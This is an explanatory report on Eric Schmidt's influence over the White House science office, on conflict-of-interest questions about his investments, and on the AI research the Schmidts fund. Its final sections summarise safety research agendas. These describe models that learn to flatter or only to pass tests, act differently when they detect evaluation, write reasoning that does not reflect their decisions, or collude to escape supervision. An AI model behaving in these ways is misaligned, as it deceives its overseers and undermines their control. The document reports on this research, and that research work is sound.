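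The White House maintained that outside funding for staff had been cleared. In March 2022, an official speaking anonymously to Pager denied that Lander had broken any ethics rule, and said that Congress had given agencies "multiple pathways" for using outside staff and that ethics counsel had approved the arrangements. The office did routinely borrow staff.

Wallace alleged that she had warned Lander that outside funding for staff violated ethics rules. Her account and the official's can both be true, because the official did not say which lawyer gave approval, when, or whether it covered Aidinoff. The president's lawyers could have overruled those in the science office, or Wallace's team could have agreed after the terms changed. A written approval for each fellow, with its date and conditions, would settle this.

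No court or ethics authority is publicly known to have found that Schmidt, Schmidt Futures, Lander or any of the staff broke the law in these arrangements. The only confirmed violation was Lander's breach of the workplace policy. The lack of other findings doesn't clear the arrangements, because no independent body is known to have examined the funding and published its conclusions.

### The replies

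Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), published the same day as the report, accused Politico of misrepresenting the organization's relationship with the science office and rejected the charge of "undue influence". It argued that the office was chronically underfunded and that the government had used pooled philanthropic money to staff agencies for more than 25 years. It said that a neutral party distributed the FAS fund according to need, and that the science office kept full control of its hires and policies. It also said that Schmidt Futures' own staff had no authority to make policy decisions there and had made none, a denial that would cover Kalil.

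Much of this is fair. Schmidt did not invent the practice, and Politico's main findings were about people and money, not about any policy that Schmidt's associates had changed. Schmidt Futures also noted that the 1976 law establishing the office encourages its director to use the "services, personnel, equipment, facilities, and information" of private organisations. But permission to borrow staff does not remove a conflict of interest, which was the lawyers' concern. The statement also did not address the email about Aidinoff, the evidence that most directly contradicts the idea that Schmidt was an arm's-length donor.

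According to FedManager, the White House replied that Schmidt had no unusual ties to the science office and that officials had dealt appropriately with any ethical issues.

### Wallace's complaint

The Government Accountability Project, a non-profit that represents whistleblowers, filed the complaint for Wallace and other staff who remained anonymous. The group sent it to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal employees, and to committees of both houses of Congress. The complainants said at least 15 people, most of them women, had reported abuse at the science office, and alleged that other managers had helped Lander. They asked for damages and for Wallace to get her old post back.

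In March 2022 Wallace was still deputy counsel. She told Pager that nobody at the White House had apologised to her directly and that the office had the "same people, same culture". The White House official replied that Wallace remained an active member of staff and that the White House would investigate any complaint against her colleagues.

No outcome appears to be public. The Office of Special Counsel keeps most of its cases confidential, so its silence does not mean it rejected the complaint. It could have closed the case, or the two sides could have settled privately.

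### Letters from Congress

Most of the early letters were about bullying. In the first, the House Science Committee's Democratic chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, and its senior Republican, Frank Lucas, asked Biden for the investigation report. The committee's Republicans announced the request on the day Lander resigned. Two days later, James Comer and Ralph Norman asked why the White House had not fired Lander immediately, according to House Oversight Committee Republicans' *Comer & Norman Probe Biden's Failure to Immediately Fire Top Science Advisor* (2022).

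| Date | From | To | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7, 2022 | Johnson and Lucas | President Biden | The report on Lander |
| February 9, 2022 | Comer and Norman | White House counsel | Delay in acting on complaints |
| March 3, 2022 | Comer, Lucas and Norman | Alondra Nelson | Conduct of other senior staff, and work messages on the Signal app |
| March 10, 2022 | House Republicans | White House | The February requests again |
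| April 26, 2022 | House Republicans | White House counsel and the Office of Government Ethics | Schmidt's involvement with the office |
| January 10, 2023 | Senator Grassley | The science office's new director | FAS fellows and contacts with Schmidt's organisations |

In their letter to Nelson, the Republicans alleged that she had joined in or tolerated abuse of staff, and that she used Signal, an encrypted messaging service, for official business. If she did use Signal this way, some of the office's discussions might be missing from its records. The allegations came from a whistleblower and were relayed by political opponents, and no public finding has confirmed them.

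By March 10 the White House had not supplied the February documents, and House Oversight Committee Republicans accused its lawyers of an "apparent decision to subvert congressional oversight". They set a new deadline of March 24. The April letters were the first in the series to concern Schmidt. One went to the Office of Government Ethics, which interprets the rules on outside pay. No answer from that office or from the White House counsel seems to have been published.

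Beyond the names of FAS fellows, Grassley asked for every record that mentioned Schmidt or his organisations, all communications with them, and an explanation of how the office checked borrowed staff for conflicts of interest. His deadline was January 24, 2023, and there is no public reply to him either.

The White House could safely ignore these letters in 2022, when Republicans were in the minority in both houses and could not issue subpoenas. In January 2023 Republicans took control of the House, and Comer and Lucas became chairs of the committees on which they had been the senior Republicans. They could then have compelled answers about Schmidt, but apparently did not, which suggests that the subject had become a lower priority for them.

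Interest had also faded in the Senate. In a May letter included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Calls on Biden Administration to Fill Leadership Gap at OSTP* (2022), Wicker complained that senior staff still faced allegations. Biden then nominated Arati Prabhakar, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to lead the office. The committee's *Wicker Remarks at Nomination Hearing* records him saying on July 20 that there was "something unseemly" about a billionaire's foundation paying staff indirectly. He noted that Prabhakar herself had business ties with Schmidt and asked her to avoid conflicts of interest. His written questions after the hearing were about emerging technologies and research security, and none mentioned Schmidt.

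### A lawsuit for the emails

Protect the Public's Trust tried to get the records through the courts. On April 7, 2022, it asked the science office for all its communications since Biden's inauguration with more than 20 organisations, including Schmidt Futures, FAS, Google and the Broad Institute. When the office asked the group to narrow the request, it supplied email domains and a list of officials, including Lander, Aidinoff, Kalil and Wallace, but refused to limit the subjects because that might exclude what it was looking for.

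On June 21 the office estimated that it would finish within four weeks. When the group sued on December 2, the office had still neither released documents nor decided whether to release any. Some of the delay was predictable because the request covered every email with Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a science office presumably writes to both constantly. A request for Kalil's messages about fellowships would have been far easier to answer and probably more revealing.

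The affair does not seem to have changed any rules on outside funding for federal staff.

### Did the office's AI policy follow Schmidt's preferences?

The office's best-known work on AI in this period was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022. It sets out five principles for automated systems: they should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect people's data, come with notice and explanation, and offer a human alternative. Nelson led the work, according to *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2025).

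The Blueprint leaned away from Schmidt's priorities, which one would not expect from an office doing his bidding. It starts from the harm that automated systems can do to people applying for a job, a loan or medical care, which was closer to the concerns of his AI commission's critics. The commission had concentrated on competition with China, and his think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), had recently attributed protective AI regulation partly to "virtue signaling", in Winters' account of one of its blog posts. Two of the people at the centre of the Schmidt story had a part in the policy. Lander had publicly proposed an AI bill of rights with Nelson in October 2021, during the dispute over Kalil, and Aidinoff's duties as chief of staff included work on "algorithmic accountability".

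The science office advises the president and cannot regulate companies, so it could not have issued binding rules whoever worked there. A sceptic could say that a non-binding Blueprint suits the technology industry, but that is weak evidence that Schmidt's associates influenced the text. Drafts showing that they had weakened it would be better evidence, but none are known.

Comer and Lucas had other objections to the Blueprint. According to ExecutiveGov, they wrote to Prabhakar on January 19, 2023, that its definition of AI and its principles differed from those in a risk framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology was about to finish. They also asked whether the science office had coordinated with other agencies. As far as the published summary shows, neither suggested that Schmidt was behind the Blueprint.

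Schmidt's agenda is easier to recognise in the science office's work on research and China. The office helped lead a task force on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers the computing power and data that big companies have. Schmidt's commission wanted something very similar. But Congress had mandated the task force, as Prabhakar noted in her written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee (*Questions for the Record*, 2022). The mandate was in the defence act that became law on January 1, 2021, before Lander or his staff had arrived. Researchers at Stanford University had also campaigned for the idea.

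Prabhakar also promised the senators that she would protect "America's AI advantage", and she backed the bill to subsidise American chip factories. Schmidt would have agreed with her on both points, as would Biden and many senators in both parties. When Ted Cruz, a Republican, asked her about controls on AI, he quoted the AI commission's 2021 report. Schmidt's ideas had reached the people questioning the science office's next director through a commission that Congress had created and paid for.

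## Did Schmidt's investments create a conflict of interest?

While Schmidt was advising the government to spend more on AI, he had money in companies that sold AI. This created at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, but nobody has publicly shown that he broke the law. "Conflict of interest" can mean a crime, a failure to report an investment, or a lawful arrangement that makes an adviser's motives look doubtful, and the evidence against Schmidt is different for each.

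| Charge | What would prove it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the criminal law | He advised on a particular matter that affected his finances, without a waiver or exemption | No example |
| Failure to disclose | He left a required holding out of his report to the government | No example |
| Appearance of a conflict | He had money in a field on which he gave official advice | Several examples |

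### What the law forbids

The conflict rule that applied to the FAS fellows comes from section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, a criminal law that also covers part-time advisers. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know it affects their own finances or those of their spouse, minor children, business partners, or any organisation they serve as a director or employee. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the fact that Schmidt's commission could only make recommendations would not be a defence. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, or a civil fine, which was $110,107 per violation in 2022.

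The answer depends largely on what counts as a "particular matter". A contract or lawsuit with a named company counts, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), so does a policy that focuses on a "discrete and identifiable class" of people or companies. In its guidance, the Office of Government Ethics gives a single industry as an example of such a class and considers whether the policy would affect that industry differently from everyone else.

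By this standard, Schmidt could not have advised the Pentagon on a contract with a company whose board he sat on. The commission's call to raise federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 was probably too broad to count, since the money could have gone to universities, agencies and companies in many fields. Its proposed tax credit for chip factories is a harder case because it targeted one industry. The law would have applied only if Schmidt knew he had a financial interest in that industry.

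An official with a conflict can withdraw from the matter, sell the investment or ask for a waiver. The official who appoints a member of an advisory committee can grant that member a waiver by certifying that the government's need for the member outweighs the potential conflict. The agency must give the public a copy of the waiver on request, though it may remove some details.

Advisers have a separate duty to disclose their holdings to the government. Part-time advisers usually do this on a confidential form, so they can comply fully without the public learning what they own. The Pentagon also makes members of its advisory committees sign a statement withdrawing from matters that could affect their reported holdings.

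These duties do not apply to private donors. As chair of his think tank, SCSP, Schmidt can own shares in AI companies and recommend policies that would raise their value. He is still subject to laws on bribery, outside pay for officials and the use of foundation money, but not to section 208. The dates of his official posts therefore matter. His term on the Defense Innovation Board had ended by September 2020, according to ExecutiveGov (2020), and the AI commission closed in October 2021.

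### What reporters found in 2022

On October 24, 2022, CNBC's Eamon Javers reported that Schmidt had helped write AI laws without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. One was a personal investment in Beacon, which uses AI to help shippers manage freight. But Schmidt had told the government about Beacon, as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren acknowledged when she cited the CNBC report in a letter to the defence secretary (Warren 2022). The complaint about Beacon was therefore that Schmidt had not told the public, and the rules did not require him to.

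A week later, Kate Kaye of the technology news site Protocol reported that Innovation Endeavors, Schmidt's venture capital firm, had invested in companies that won federal contracts worth millions of dollars, some of them while Schmidt chaired the board or the commission. The companies included Rebellion Defense, which makes military software, and Duality Technologies, which won work from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, during his time at the commission.

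Kaye put the total that Schmidt and his business partners had invested in AI companies at more than $2 billion, only part of which was his own money. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, summarising another outlet's report, gives at least 57 AI investments by Schmidt's own venture funds and others in which he had a stake. An investor in someone else's fund does not normally choose its companies and may not know what they all are, so the count is better evidence of how widely his money was spread than of his intentions.

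The focus on start-ups may also overlook Schmidt's largest interest, his shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. He owed most of his fortune to Google and still held Alphabet shares while he chaired the commission. Higher government spending on AI and cloud computing could help Alphabet more than it would help any freight start-up. In 2017, about a year after Schmidt joined the Defense Innovation Board, Google won a $17 million Pentagon subcontract to analyse drone footage. Schmidt said he had no part in it.

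Schmidt was open about some of this overlap, but an interest that everyone knows about can still create the appearance of a conflict. At the commission's first public event, in November 2019, he sat beside a Google executive and the general in charge of the Pentagon's AI centre, and joked that he worked "with and for both of them". He then invited both to explain why the drone project had been more successful than the press had reported. Guyer, a journalist who profiled Rebellion for *The American Prospect*, thought Schmidt was in effect using a government event to market Google.

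### Warren's ten questions

In a letter to the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, on December 13, 2022, Warren argued that Schmidt had a "clear conflict of interest" because the commission's recommendations could send money to him and his partners. As evidence of the commission's influence, she noted that the Senate's draft of the next defence act included an extra $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations. She also quoted Schmidt's boast that the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion".

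These figures show why the commission's advice mattered, but not who profited from it. Warren did not trace any of the $75 million to a company in which Schmidt had invested, and he may have exaggerated the commission's part in the bill when he boasted about it. Elsewhere in the letter, she made the more defensible claim that his investments and the lack of public disclosure created an appearance of profiteering.

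Her ten questions were more useful than her accusations. She asked whether Schmidt or any other member had received a waiver, whether the Pentagon had asked anyone to sell investments or withdraw from meetings, and whether it knew what Innovation Endeavors owned. A waiver would have allowed Schmidt to take part in matters that affected his investments. Without a waiver or a general exemption, he would have had to withdraw from those matters, and records of his withdrawals would show whether he did.

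Warren gave Austin until January 17, 2023, to reply. No reply appears to be public. In July 2023, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) listed the letter among her past efforts but did not mention a reply in that entry. Austin took office in January 2021, after Schmidt had left the Defense Innovation Board, so part of any reply would have had to come from records made under Austin's predecessors.

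Warren also promoted her bill, which would have made agencies publish ethics information about their advisers, including which matters each adviser had to avoid. The bill would have held part-time advisers to the same ethics laws as other federal employees.

### Rebellion Defense

Rebellion is the strongest example of overlap between Schmidt's official work and his investments. Chris Lynch, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, founded the company in 2019 with Nicole Camarillo and Oliver Lewis. The service brought software experts into the military for short periods, and Schmidt had urged Congress in 2018 to expand it. Lynch told Defense One (2019) that the company's plans included AI, machine learning and computer vision.

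Schmidt left Alphabet's board in June 2019, and Innovation Endeavors invested in Rebellion a month later. He also joined Rebellion's board. At the time, he still chaired the Defense Innovation Board and the AI commission. Rebellion raised $63 million that year from several investors, but the size of Schmidt's stake does not appear to be public.

Guyer found that Rebellion's website had no biography of Schmidt and linked his photograph to his official Defense Innovation Board profile. Lynch and his partners evidently saw Schmidt's government post as a selling point. This does not show that Schmidt used the post to help Rebellion, but an adviser who wanted to keep the two roles separate should have asked the company to remove the link.

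The best-known contract came in November 2020, when the Air Force chose Rebellion for its Advanced Battle Management System, a project to connect aircraft, sensors and computers. The contract was worth "up to $950 million", but that was a ceiling, and the Air Force had not promised Rebellion anything close to it. Rebellion was one of two dozen companies that joined the project at about the same time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rebellion Defense*.

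Section 208 would have barred Schmidt from giving official advice on this contract. He was a director of Rebellion, so the law treated its financial interests as his own, whatever the size of his stake. There is no sign that he advised on the contract. He had already left the Defense Innovation Board, and the AI commission did not award contracts.

People also moved between Rebellion and the government in both directions:

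- Camarillo was still working for Army Cyber Command when Rebellion was looking for investors, and its pitch mentioned her post.
- Bob Daigle, the Pentagon's director of cost assessment until 2019, became one of Rebellion's first executives.
- Ash Carter, who had put Schmidt on the Defense Innovation Board as defence secretary, advised the company.
- Two employees, Victor Garcia and David Holmes, joined Biden's transition team in November 2020. Garcia helped coordinate its work on the Pentagon.
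- David Recordon, an early adviser to Rebellion, became a technology director in the Biden White House.

Garcia's role is the most sensitive of these, because a transition team studies a department before new leaders take over, and the Pentagon was Rebellion's main customer. The role shows that the company had access, but the Air Force had announced its contract with Rebellion days before the team was named. Some of those who complained had interests of their own. Guyer quoted executives from Oracle, which competed with Google for government business, and Yelp, a persistent critic of Google.

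Guyer also claimed that Rebellion won contracts partly because it paid for research recommending products like its own. In 2020 Rebellion funded a task force on AI and intelligence at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Avril Haines, the task force's co-chair, became director of national intelligence, and Kathleen Hicks, a senior adviser to it, became deputy defence secretary. CSIS defended its scholars' independence. Guyer did not identify a contract that resulted from the research, so his evidence does not fully support his claim.

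Rebellion Defense reached a valuation of $1 billion in September 2021, while Schmidt was still on its board, according to Nextgov's *Defense Tech Startup Led by Former Government Leaders Reaches $1 Billion Valuation* (2021). He therefore had a personal stake in the company's success during the commission's last weeks. By December 2022, Rebellion was in enough trouble that *The Dangerous Mess at a Defense Tech Startup* (Patja, McBrien and Guyer, 2022) compared it with Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Rebellion appointed a new chief executive in December 2023 and announced a contract for a Navy networking project two months later, well after Schmidt had left both advisory bodies.

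### America's Frontier Fund

America's Frontier Fund raises a different problem, because the overlap is mainly between private organisations. It is a non-profit modelled on In-Q-Tel, a venture firm backed by the CIA. The fund's chief executive, Gilman Louie, served on Schmidt's AI commission, was a consultant to the Defense Innovation Board and chaired FAS. Michèle Flournoy, a member of SCSP's board of advisers, was a director of the fund.

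FAS's Day One Project proposed that the government create a "Foundational Tech Fund", also modelled on In-Q-Tel. It asked Congress for $5 billion a year for ten years and wanted the departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy to be involved. According to the Tech Transparency Project, America's Frontier Fund expected the same three departments to be its main government clients.

FAS had therefore published a proposal that could have brought a lot of public money to a fund its own chair was running. Schmidt money had supported both organisations. A careful charity would have kept Louie out of any decision about the proposal and told readers about his other job. It is not publicly known whether FAS did either.

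Section 208 applied to Louie as a commissioner until October 2021, but not to his work for FAS, which is a private organisation. If he was already running the fund by then, he would have needed a waiver to advise the government on money meant for the fund.

Schmidt's possible gain is less direct because he cannot collect profits on a charitable grant. He would benefit financially only if the fund helped companies he had separately invested in. The Tech Transparency Project raised this possibility in its report on the FAS fellows but did not identify a company that had received the fund's money.

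### Matching proposals to investments

In much of its work on Schmidt, the Tech Transparency Project takes a proposal from a group he funds, or a job held by one of the group's fellows, and looks for his investments in companies in the same field. When it finds one, it concludes that he could profit. This method is good for finding useful questions, but it cannot show that Schmidt influenced a decision or made money from it.

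Some of the matches are weak even as leads. The investigators linked the FAS fellows at the Department of Energy to three of Schmidt's energy investments, including PowerGen, a solar company that works in Africa and had little obvious connection to the fellows' work. They linked an immigration fellow to Rebellion because a Rebellion engineer had met some of the company's founders while working with the immigration agency, which is weak evidence that Rebellion had a contract with the agency. They also presented Convergent Research as a way for Schmidt to invest in biology start-ups, although it was part of his charitable foundation until 2022 and could not pay him profits.

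Schmidt invested so widely that a match between his holdings and a technology proposal does little to show whether he was seeking profit or promoting policies he believed in. Tech Transparency Project put his fortune at about $21 billion and described a "vast portfolio" of start-ups. If a person's investments cover eight in ten fields of technology, about eight in ten technology proposals will match one of them by chance, whatever the person's motive.

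Showing that a government decision benefited one of his companies because of him would require evidence of four things:

1. Schmidt had a financial interest in the company when officials made the decision.
2. He, or someone acting for him, tried to influence it.
3. Officials would probably have decided differently otherwise.
4. The company gained as a result.

Rebellion had Schmidt's backing, which is good evidence of the first point, and it won a contract, which is some evidence of the fourth. Evidence for the second and third is missing, but emails about the contract, records of his meetings or notes from the officials who chose the winners could supply it. A prosecutor would have less to prove, because section 208 forbids taking part in the matter whether or not the company gains, but would still have to show that Schmidt took part in an official capacity.

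Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* draws on a better range of records, including records of White House meetings and lobbying disclosures. These can help show that Schmidt and his associates tried to influence the law. But the group said only that the law "could" benefit his investments, and chipmakers had their own reasons to lobby for chip subsidies.

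### The case for Schmidt

Schmidt's defenders can point to his ethics disclosure to the commission, which was 38 pages long, while most other members' were between 7 and 11. Robert Work, the vice-chair, told Guyer that members watched for possible conflicts at meetings and kept discussions away from "particular commercial interests". The commission was therefore aware of the problem, but its members were policing themselves, and several worked for companies that sold computing to the government.

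There is also good reason to think that Schmidt believed what he said. By 2016, three years before Rebellion existed, he was already pressing the Pentagon to adopt AI. When Google employees objected to military work, he predicted that entrepreneurs would set up new companies to do it. He then invested in one, as someone who thought the country needed such companies might.

The sums also make simple greed a less likely explanation. At a valuation of $1 billion, each percent of Rebellion was worth $10 million on paper, or about 0.05% of a $21 billion fortune. A person that rich may care more about influence, or about being proved right, than about another $10 million. But neither sincerity nor wealth is a defence under section 208. An adviser can honestly believe that the government should buy more of what his companies sell, and owning them may make it harder for him to question that belief.

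In 2019 Schmidt's private foundation put $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with AI companies in its portfolio, according to Quartz. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* treats this as a contradiction, because he was publicly warning about Chinese AI at the time. The investment was certainly awkward for him as the commission's chair, but it does not suggest he was promoting his own holdings. Tougher policies towards China would more likely have reduced its value than increased it, and any gain would have gone to the foundation.

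### Rockets, expos and the Pentagon since 2025

Schmidt's largest known investment in a single company came after he left the commission. In March 2025 he was taking on the struggling rocket company Relativity Space, according to Axios' *Eric Schmidt seeks to reboot Relativity Space* (2025). He became its chief executive and invested nearly $800 million, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Bloomberg's *A Rocket Maker Burned Through Cash, Then Eric Schmidt Swooped In* (2025). This is more than twelve times what all of Rebellion's investors provided in 2019, and about 4 percent of the fortune Tech Transparency Project estimated in 2022. The argument that he is too rich to care about one company is much weaker for an investment of this size.

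The American government is a major buyer of rocket launches, so Schmidt's relationship with the Pentagon matters again. The interviewer in the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025), recorded at a conference in May 2025, introduced him as someone who "consults with the Pentagon on military intelligence", though this may have been imprecise. If he held an official post, section 208 would have barred him from advising on launch contracts that affected Relativity unless he had a waiver, but it would not have applied if he was only giving informal advice as a private citizen.

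SCSP gives him another way to reach the same officials. Goldman (2025) saw technology executives, politicians and uniformed army officers at its AI+ Expo in June 2025, with Schmidt at the centre of the event. That year SCSP also published *China's Space Cowboys*, a report on Chinese industry, while Schmidt, its chair, was running the American rocket company Relativity. There is no evidence that he commissioned the report to help Relativity, but readers could judge SCSP's advice better if it listed his relevant investments with each report. Warren's proposed disclosure rules for advisory committees would not require this, because SCSP is a private organisation.

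## What AI research do the Schmidts fund?

Eric and Wendy Schmidt also pay for AI research, mostly at universities and now mainly through Schmidt Sciences. Their main programmes are AI2050, which gives fellowships to researchers working on a set list of problems; a fellowship for scientists who use AI in other fields; and grants for research on making advanced AI safe. The safety grants fund work on some problems that the national AI commission and SCSP have largely not addressed, including how people could lose control of an AI system.

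### AI2050 and its hard problems

The Schmidts launched AI2050 in early 2022 and promised it $125 million over five years. Eric Schmidt chairs it with James Manyika, who had been an unpaid senior adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. The programme asks researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has been very good for society, and then to work out which problems people must have solved. The newest fellows still start from this question, according to *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026).

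Manyika's own answer, *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, lists ten problems that guide the programme's grants. The table paraphrases them.

| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 1. Overcome the scientific limits of current AI, on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| | 2. Make AI accurate, secure, fair and robust |
| | 3. Keep increasingly powerful AI under control and in line with human aims |
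| Impact | 4. Use AI on great challenges such as disease and climate change |
| | 5. Manage its economic effects |
| | 6. Give more countries and people a part in developing it |
| Responsibility | 7. Introduce AI responsibly in different settings and cultures |
| | 8. Manage misuse, competition and coordination between countries and companies |
| Co-evolution | 9. Help governments and other institutions keep up |
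| | 10. Work out what it means to be human when machines do much of the work |

Manyika defines "solving" a problem flexibly, to include making dramatic progress on it or staying well ahead of it as AI advances. The list is broad enough to cover almost any serious research on AI. Its aims can also conflict, since progress on the first problem would make the third more urgent. Manyika promised regular updates, but the current version dates from June 2023.

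The eighth problem is the closest to Schmidt's policy work. Manyika describes its "economic, geopolitical and national security stakes", language that SCSP might also use. But his examples include AI treaties that countries could verify and ways to avoid a race in which developers neglect safety, whereas SCSP describes its aim as winning a competition.

### Who gets the fellowships

AI2050 mainly funds individuals. At the launch, Schmidt Futures said fellows would be nominated, and it named the first five, all established academics. They included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the philosopher John Tasioulas and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was working on AI that could be mathematically proven safe. The 2023 senior fellows included the chemist Kelly Chibale and the artist Stephanie Dinkins.

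The programme has since grown, mostly by adding early-career researchers. The table's 2023 figures combine up to $7 million for senior fellows (from Schmidt Futures) with up to $5.5 million for early-career fellows (from Schmidt Sciences). The later figures come from Schmidt Sciences (2024), the University of Oxford's *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship*, and Kohlhaas's *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (2026).

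| Cohort | Fellows | Total awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 senior, plus early-career fellows | Up to $12.5 million |
| 2024 | 25 | Up to $12 million |
| 2025 | 28 | More than $18 million |
| 2026 | 6 senior, 22 early-career | Up to $16 million |

Funding for these four cohorts adds up to about $58.5 million, less than half of the $125 million the Schmidts promised over the five years ending in early 2027. The sum leaves out the first cohort and any extra money that fellows received for computing and joint projects, which would have to total more than $66 million to close the gap. The Schmidts have therefore probably spent less on AI2050 than they planned, or are spending the money more slowly.

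The individual grants are moderately large. In 2023, an early-career fellow could receive up to $300,000 over two years, and there was enough money to give each of the seven senior fellows $1 million. The average 2026 award is about $570,000 over three years, which could pay for one or two junior researchers and some computing.

### Three of the 2026 projects

Several of the newest fellows are studying whether people can trust AI that acts on its own. Francis Bach, a mathematician at the French research institute Inria, plans to build an external audit for AI systems that use tools or plan experiments. The audit starts from written safety limits that a system must respect. It then combines records of the system's behaviour with controlled tests to determine whether the evidence supports an action, or whether the system needs more information or should leave the decision to someone else. ELLIS,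 a European network of AI researchers, describes the project in its announcement of the awards.

Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University wants to steer the general-purpose models that control robots so that the robots interpret instructions better, predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help when they need it. Developers now train these models on huge datasets that outsiders cannot inspect, and the robots can behave unpredictably once in use.

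Daniel Fried, also at Carnegie Mellon, studies teams of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He is looking for ways to let one agent check that another has kept a commitment, and to let people follow how it checked.

These projects have no findings yet, since Schmidt Sciences announced the fellows only on October 1, 2026. Other fellows in the cohort aim to make AI more capable. Bernhard Schölkopf, for example, wants to build models that learn cause and effect by acting and experimenting. Such models could help scientists but would also be more powerful.

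### Fellowships for using AI in science

The Schmidt AI in Science fellowships support postdoctoral researchers and aim to spread AI methods through other sciences. The University of Toronto, one of the participating universities, now has its third cohort. The university's *Meet U of T’s newest cohort* reports that four fellows from the second cohort won a further grant from Schmidt Sciences and held a workshop in November 2025 on foundation models, which are large AI models adaptable to many tasks.

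Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists these fellowships under "Science Systems" rather than under its AI centre, so a count of the AI centre's grants alone would miss them. The fellowships have little direct connection to AI policy, although the people they train may later advise governments on science.

The Schmidts also fund applications of AI outside the sciences. In October 2026, Schmidt Sciences awarded $10 million to a research programme on AI and the humanities, as much as it had given to its first round of safety projects.

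### The safety grants

Schmidt Sciences announced that first round on February 11, 2025, with 27 projects sharing $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each. It asked for practical and scientifically sound ways to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so that they would be less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, offered the researchers computing power, and OpenAI offered access to its models.

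The grantees hold very different views of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is among the best-known scientists warning about its dangers. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a sceptical book about what AI can do. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon studies how attackers can make AI models misbehave. In the university's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, he described his work under the grant as addressing "AI safety and robustness". He tests language models and also sat on the board of OpenAI, which sells them, so he had a duty to the company.

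By 2026 the programme was called the Science of Trustworthy AI and was offering much larger grants. Smaller projects could get up to $1 million, and larger ones $1 million to $5 million or more. A single $5 million grant would equal half of the first round's total funding. Schmidt Sciences invited proposals by May 17 for projects lasting one to three years.

AI2050 selects its fellows from nominations, but this call was open to researchers anywhere in the world. Staff and outside reviewers would judge proposals on criteria including rigour, cost and potential to reduce risk. Schmidt Sciences warned applicants not to propose a new test without showing that it would measure the right thing. It also wanted them to explain what people would learn if a project failed. It promised decisions by the summer, but in November its home page featured new awards for AI2050 and the humanities and none from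 this call.

Schmidt Sciences made two other calls for AI safety research proposals in 2026. One was a pilot in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for research on ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. The other, a joint call with Google DeepMind and others, offered up to $10 million for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact (Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026)).

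### What the programme counts as safety

*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a research agenda from Schmidt Sciences, contains the questions for the 2026 grants. It compares AI development to alchemy, with developers adding data and computing power, training for longer and hoping that the result behaves well. Schmidt Sciences is mainly concerned with misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

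The agenda distinguishes two causes. Misspecification means that developers reward the wrong thing. If they want a helpful model but reward it whenever users approve of an answer, it may learn to flatter. Underspecification means that the training is consistent with more than one lesson, and the model learns an unintended one. A model that passes every safety test may have learned to be safe or only to pass tests, and developers may not find out which until conditions change.

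Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to measure how misaligned current systems are and to predict when the problem will get worse. This includes studying whether the risk grows steadily or appears suddenly as models become more capable, and which warning signs during training predict trouble after release.

Schmidt Sciences is also looking for tests that predict behaviour in real use, and for training methods that change what a model has learned and not just what it says. One reason is that some models behave differently when they detect a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. Another is that developers can read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but that text may not reflect how it reached its decision.

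The agenda also covers supervising AI that is better than people at a given task. One proposed method is debate, in which models argue opposing sides so that a less capable judge can spot mistakes. Another is to split a hard task into steps that are easier to check. Schmidt Sciences wants experiments that show when these methods work and when they fail. It also asks how groups of AI agents might collude to escape supervision.

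Loss of control is thus one of the programme's main subjects, which takes it well beyond the AI commission's focus on reliability. The programme also covers reliability, since many of its questions are about models that behave well in training and badly elsewhere.

Misuse gets less attention. Schmidt Sciences named it as a concern in 2025, but none of the three aims in the 2026 agenda is about people who deliberately use AI to build weapons or break into computers. Research on attacks against models only partly addresses misuse, because a criminal may misuse a model that is working as its developers intended.

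Schmidt Sciences' agenda lists questions it hopes proposals will address, but the organization also accepts proposals that match none of them. A breakdown of its grants by subject would therefore be better evidence of how much research on loss of control it funds.

### How much is research and how much is policy?

On paper, AI2050 alone is nearly twice the size of SCSP, but the fellowships that can be counted total about as much a year as SCSP cost in 2022.

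| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI2050, as promised | $25 million a year | 2022–2027 |
| AI2050 awards to new fellows | About $14.6 million a year | 2023–2026 |
| First round of safety grants | $10 million | 2025 |
| SCSP | $13.4 million | 2022 |
| All charitable spending by the Schmidt Fund | $315.9 million | 2024 |

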